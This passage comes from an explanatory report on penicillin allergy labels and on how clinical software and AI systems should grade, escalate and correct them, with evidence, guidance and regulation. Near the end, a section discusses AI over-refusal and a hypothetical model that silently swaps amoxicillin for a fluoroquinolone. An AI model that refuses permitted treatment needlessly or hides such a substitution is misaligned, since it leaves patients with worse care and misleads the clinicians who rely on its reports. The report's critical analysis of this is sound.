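| Confirmed not allergic | Allows the order and keeps the old entry as history |

Hospitals can improve the data, though slowly. Molloy and colleagues describe one team that added allergy questions to a standard note template and had pharmacists check the answers. The share of complete labels rose from 20% to 45% in a year. New labels also tend to be better than old ones. *Point prevalence survey of antibiotic allergies in hospitalized patients* (Sirkeoja, Viskari and colleagues, 2025) found that staff at a Finnish hospital had recorded the type of reaction for 93% of antibiotic allergies from the past five years, but only 64% of older ones. The older ones made up 86% of the total, so better forms alone would take decades to fix the problem.

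Severity grades are useful only if they are accurate. Staff at the American clinic had filled in the severity field, but the high-risk flags almost never matched the allergists' assessments. The National Allergy Council wants severity graded only by people trained to do it, which should help with new entries. For existing entries, software should give little weight to a severity grade from an unknown source. It also needs a rule for blank fields, because treating a blank as "mild" may allow penicillin for someone who had anaphylaxis, while treating it as "severe" would turn most labels back into absolute blocks.

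The guideline also tells staff to record the specific drug, such as ampicillin, instead of "penicillin". This stops one reaction from ruling out every penicillin, but a block that is too narrow could allow a closely related drug that the patient is also allergic to. In the guideline's example, a patient reacted to amoxicillin, and an assessment found an allergy to all aminopenicillins and to the cephalosporins with a matching side chain. The record should then list amoxicillin as the cause and the two groups as the drugs to avoid. Until that assessment is done, the software has no information on how far the allergy extends.

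### Checking the label against later doses

A later course of penicillin without a reaction is some of the best evidence that a label is false, and hospitals often have a record of it. Sirkeoja and colleagues checked the records of 113 inpatients with a penicillin label and interviewed patients when the records were incomplete. Of these patients, 40% had received penicillin since their reaction, some of them by accident. Including patients whose reactions had not been allergic, 46% were eligible to have the label removed without a test. The check took less than a minute per patient. Nobody gave these patients a supervised dose afterwards, so the study doesn't show how many of the 46% were tolerant.

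Olans and colleagues want regulators to make this check compulsory. Their 2025 proposal would require every beta-lactam allergy alert to show the patient's past beta-lactam doses next to the allergy entry, with a one-click link to the details. They also propose a diagnostic code for people who have tolerated a beta-lactam despite a label, so that other hospitals can see the evidence. They argue that record systems already hold both kinds of data. They offer the two-part alert as a hypothesis and report no test of it. Prescribers who dismiss nearly every alert without reading it might dismiss this one too.

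How much a later dose should count depends on whether the patient took it. Suppose a patient's chance of true allergy is 5%, and one in ten truly allergic people would get through a course without a noticeable reaction. If a nurse recorded giving every dose, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

Now suppose the record shows only that a pharmacy dispensed the drug, and that three in ten such courses are never taken. An allergic patient would then have a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 probability of an uneventful record, and the chance of allergy would fall only to 1.9%. These inputs are invented, but software should treat a dispensed course as weaker evidence than an observed dose.

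Dates can also mislead the software. If a patient with an old rash label has anaphylaxis after a new course of amoxicillin, emergency staff may see that "penicillin" is already on the allergy list and add nothing. The GP's system then shows an old label followed by an apparently uneventful course. A safe check would look for an emergency visit, a new allergy note or an adrenaline prescription soon after the dose.

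Ireland's Health Service Executive warns in *Penicillin and Cephalosporin Allergy* that people who have tolerated penicillin may still become allergic to it later, although the risk is usually very low. This risk also applies to people without an allergy label, so it is a reason to watch for reactions but not to keep refusing the drug.

### Asking the missing questions

Patients may be able to clarify what the record leaves uncertain. The three PEN-FAST questions take a few minutes, and a language model could ask them in the patient's own language at any hour. Molloy and colleagues describe simpler versions that hospitals have tried, such as prompts for nurses to complete a risk questionnaire and phone apps that patients or their families fill in. In Wales, AWTTC's *History-based penicillin allergy de-labelling in adults* (2026) provides a one-page question template, a search that finds labelled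 patients in GP records and a text message inviting them to an assessment. GP practices can use these to ask the questions before patients are ill.

Answers can be wrong in either direction. Margaret McNaughton had denied having any allergies, so a system that accepted a denial as proof would have failed her. Answers should be able to raise caution immediately, but a denial alone shouldn't cancel a recorded severe reaction. An account of specific later doses deserves more weight, even when it comes from a relative and contradicts an official form, as in Oriel Vasey's case.

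Some patients are too ill or confused to answer, and others don't remember the details. Software can still work with a partial history by assuming the worst plausible answer. For a rash in infancy with unknown treatment, the worst possible PEN-FAST score is 1. The worst possible score for an unknown reaction at an unknown date is 5, so that patient needs a clinician.

### Escalating to a named clinician

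A flat refusal leaves the prescriber to find another drug, whereas an escalation asks someone to make a decision, so it works only if someone is available to make it. Clinicians interviewed for *Rationalizing antibiotic prescribing for bacterial pneumonia in patients with reported penicillin allergy* had allergy specialists available to remove labels. One consultant called referral best practice but did not know how many colleagues would bother for a short course of antibiotics. An escalation sent to a general inbox would probably fail too, because the patient would finish the substitute antibiotic before anyone replied.

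The Heidelberg pilot in *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* divided the work by risk. Clinical pharmacists removed low-risk labels without routine specialist review. They sent moderate-risk patients to infectious disease specialists, who decided whether to give a test dose of 500 mg of amoxicillin. The Finnish figures suggest how much specialist time such a division could save. Of the 113 labelled patients, 52 needed no test and another 45 had low PEN-FAST scores. The other 16 (14%) scored high enough to need more than a direct oral challenge.

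The National Allergy Council is stricter about overrides. It wants an appropriate professional, such as an allergy specialist or a second consultant, to authorise them, and the prescriber to record the reason and what happened after the dose. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode about 275 allergy alerts a day. No hospital could find a second consultant to authorise that many overrides, so the rule is practical only after needless alerts are removed, which the council also recommends.

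Because escalation delays treatment, the software should name the person responsible, set a deadline that suits the infection and recommend treatment for the meantime. It should also include the evidence it has found. A message that reads "penicillin allergy, please review" makes the clinician repeat the search, and a busy clinician may approve or refuse by habit.

### Proposing corrections to the record

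If nobody corrects the entry, the next prescriber has to go through all this again. Elkhalifa and colleagues describe software that would suggest downgrading a penicillin allergy after the patient had tolerated amoxicillin during an earlier admission. They say whether to allow such "write-back" is now as much a question of governance as of technology. When a language model has summarised the history, they want every statement to link to the source record and a clinician to sign off before the allergy entry changes.

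Simple rules can already correct records on a large scale. Molloy and colleagues cite a team that repaired more than 130,000 high-risk allergy labels, over 50,000 of them automatically. They also suggest an alert for patients who have an amoxicillin allergy label but receive amoxicillin in hospital. It would appear 12 hours after the dose, or when the doctor signs the discharge order, and link to the allergy entry. Twelve hours is long enough to rule out most immediate reactions but not a delayed rash, so the entry should at first record only that the patient tolerated a dose.

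Wrongly deleting an allergy label is more dangerous than a wrong alert, because the label can then disappear from every connected system. The National Allergy Council wants records to show who removed a label, when and why, and to keep the old entry where it no longer triggers alerts. It also says staff should change a label only after discussing it with the patient. This would prevent software from removing labels in bulk without patients' knowledge, even when the removals are correct, and it gives patients a chance to mention a reaction that no record contains.

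The guideline recommends a warning when someone tries to re-enter a deleted label. This warning could discourage a nurse from recording a new reaction. The Australasian Society of Clinical Immunology and Allergy (ASCIA, 2020) cautioned that a negative penicillin test is not conclusive for life. The warning should therefore include a question about whether the patient has reacted to penicillin since the test, and the system should accept the label at once if the answer is yes.

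### One patient under a flat block and a graded one

Under a flat block, the invented woman with pneumonia gets a fluoroquinolone, and her "penicillin: rash" entry stays as it was.

Under the graded design, the software finds no date, severity or verification status in the allergy entry, so it holds the order and searches her other records. Her GP's system shows a course of amoxicillin for a tooth infection ten years ago. The software asks whether she took it, whether anything happened and whether she has reacted to any antibiotic since. She remembers finishing the capsules without trouble and has had no reactions since. The software shows the doctor both the entry and the later course, and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin and asks the nurses to watch her after the first dose. After treatment, a named pharmacist reviews the proposed correction, discusses it with her and signs it.

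If there had been no later course, her chance of allergy would have stayed at about 5%. The software would have sent the case to the pharmacist to consider an oral challenge, and would have recommended a suitable cephalosporin in the meantime. She might still not have received amoxicillin during this illness, because many programmes exclude unstable patients from challenges.

The graded design clearly does better if she can take penicillin. The comparison is less one-sided if she is truly allergic:

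| Her situation | Flat block | Graded design |
|---|---|---|
| The record correctly describes recent anaphylaxis | Protects her | Protects her |
| The entry says "rash", but she had anaphylaxis | Protects her | Can fail if nobody remembers what happened |
| She became allergic after the dental course | Protects her by luck, through the old label | Can fail if it doesn't ask about reactions since then |
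| This hospital's record has no label | Fails | Can protect her if it searches other records and questions every patient |
| Penicillin is the only good treatment | Leaves her with a worse drug | Sends her case to a specialist |

In the second and third rows, a flat block prevents a reaction that the graded design might cause. Anyone who introduces a graded constraint should expect a few such reactions and try to make them survivable by observing the first dose and keeping adrenaline nearby. In the last row, the specialist may be able to desensitise her. According to ASCIA, this can make a patient temporarily tolerant, but it requires a validated protocol and hospital supervision.

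### Who may reassess a label

A graded design needs people with the authority to act on a patient's risk level, and recent guidance gives more clinicians that authority. ASCIA replaced its 2020 statement in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ASCIA Updates Risk-Based Guidance for Adult Penicillin-Allergy Labels*, a panel of 27 experts agreed on four risk groups for adults. For patients at minimal risk, a clinician may consider removing the label without a test. For those at low risk, who can include people who had a simple rash at least five years ago, the clinician may consider an oral challenge, even outside hospital. Patients at intermediate or high risk should see a specialist. Trained staff who are ready to treat anaphylaxis should lead any challenge.

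Based on her childhood rash, the woman with pneumonia would probably fall into the low-risk group. The guidance covers only adults, and ASCIA plans to update its advice on children in early 2027. The National Allergy Council's *Penicillin Allergy Awareness Program* encourages GPs to assess low-risk patients themselves and offers them free specialist advice.

European guidance has moved in the same direction. All registered healthcare professionals can use AWTTC's Welsh resource to remove very low-risk labels based on history alone. Joean, Sermet and colleagues (2026) wrote *ESCMID clinical guidelines on the evaluation and management of a reported antibiotic allergy* for clinicians who are not allergists. They consider either direct removal or a controlled challenge appropriate when the history suggests a low or very low likelihood of true allergy.

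The safety evidence for low-risk patients has also grown. AusDoc's *Penicillin allergy label removed from more than 1300 Aussies after world-leading trial* reports on 1,573 low-risk hospital patients in eight countries who were offered an oral challenge. Seventy-one had a positive result and six had a serious adverse event, but none had anaphylaxis or needed intensive care. If all 1,573 took the drug, the upper 95% limit on the risk of anaphylaxis is about one in 520.

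All this guidance is for health professionals, not software acting alone. The National Allergy Council would restrict changes in allergy status to professionals who know the patient well and have enough training. The restriction covers adding labels as well as removing them, which could delay the recording of a real reaction. If an untrained carer sees a patient's throat swell after a dose, a provisional entry should go in the record that day, regardless of who makes it.

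### What AI developers say about refusals and absolute limits

Anthropic's constitution warns against overcautious refusal and suggests alternatives, such as helping with part of a task or finding a safer route to the same goal. If Claude does decline, it should say so and not pass off a weaker answer as its best. A model that swapped amoxicillin for a fluoroquinolone without saying so would fall short of that standard. A better reply would tell the doctor that the allergy entry was the only reason for the change, so the doctor could question the entry.

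OpenAI introduced its safe-completion approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier refusal training taught models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. Safe-completion training scores the answer itself, roughly as

reward = helpfulness × safety

The model may answer fully, give a limited answer, or decline and offer safe alternatives. OpenAI developed the method mainly for requests that could serve good or bad purposes, such as questions about biology, and reported that it made models safer and more helpful.

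This is closer to a graded constraint than a flat refusal is, but it wouldn't solve the penicillin problem by itself. The two scores are multiplied, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total score of zero however helpful it is. If the grader treats every allergy entry as true and the substitute as harmless, training will favour the fluoroquinolone. The safety score would have to include the substitute's risks and the chance that the label is false.

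Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's absolute limits depend on an entry in a patient's record. Anthropic's hard constraints don't cover medicines, and OpenAI's method is based on the content of the answer. A rule against penicillin for patients labelled allergic would normally come from the hospital or software company that deploys the model. Anthropic lets these operators restrict what Claude does if there is plausibly a legitimate reason, such as patient safety. Whoever writes the rule is therefore best placed to make it reflect how reliable the record is.

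### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Hospitals that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

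These duties would support a graded design, but they don't require a hospital to verify an allergy label before software acts on it. A database could represent a hospital's patients well and still contain thousands of false labels. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

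In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026. Ordinary drug-allergy warnings generally qualify, so no regulator checks how often they are wrong before a hospital turns them on. The FDA does recommend that such software point out missing or unexpected patient data, which would include an allergy entry with no reaction or date. An AI system that prescribes on its own or advises patients directly isn't exempt, because no professional reviews the basis for its recommendations.

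### Measuring both errors

Hospitals could start to fill this gap with their own data. The National Allergy Council asks them to review incidents involving missed allergies and incorrect labels, and to monitor how often and why clinicians override alerts. It also asks them to record what happens after an override. It does not ask them to do the same for orders that clinicians cancel because of an alert, although over-refusal causes harm through these cancellations.

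A fuller log would record every penicillin order for a labelled patient, the evidence the software found, its decision and the drug the patient received. Staff would check after 90 days for a second course of antibiotics, a reaction to the substitute, *C. difficile*, MRSA or readmission. These outcomes alone wouldn't show what the refusals caused, because patients refused penicillin may be sicker than those who receive it. A hospital could get a fairer comparison by introducing the graded design ward by ward in random order. Before that, it could run the design silently beside the existing alerts and have specialists review the cases where the two give different results.

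Allergy tests can show how many refusals were mistaken. A hospital could choose refused patients at random, exclude those for whom a test dose is unsafe, and offer the rest an assessment once they have recovered. If 180 of 200 tested patients tolerated penicillin, the over-refusal rate among testable patients would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. In SPACE, 58% of the people approached declined, so the hospital might have to approach about 480 patients to test 200. It should also compare the histories of those who accept and those who decline, because people who had frightening reactions may be more likely to decline.

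Under-refusals are rarer, so measuring them takes more patients. The hospital should count reactions separately in patients whom the software cleared and in patients who had no label, because the causes and remedies are different. It would need about 3,000 cleared patients in a row without a severe reaction to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A hospital that clears ten patients a week would take almost six years to reach that, so hospitals using the same design should pool their results.
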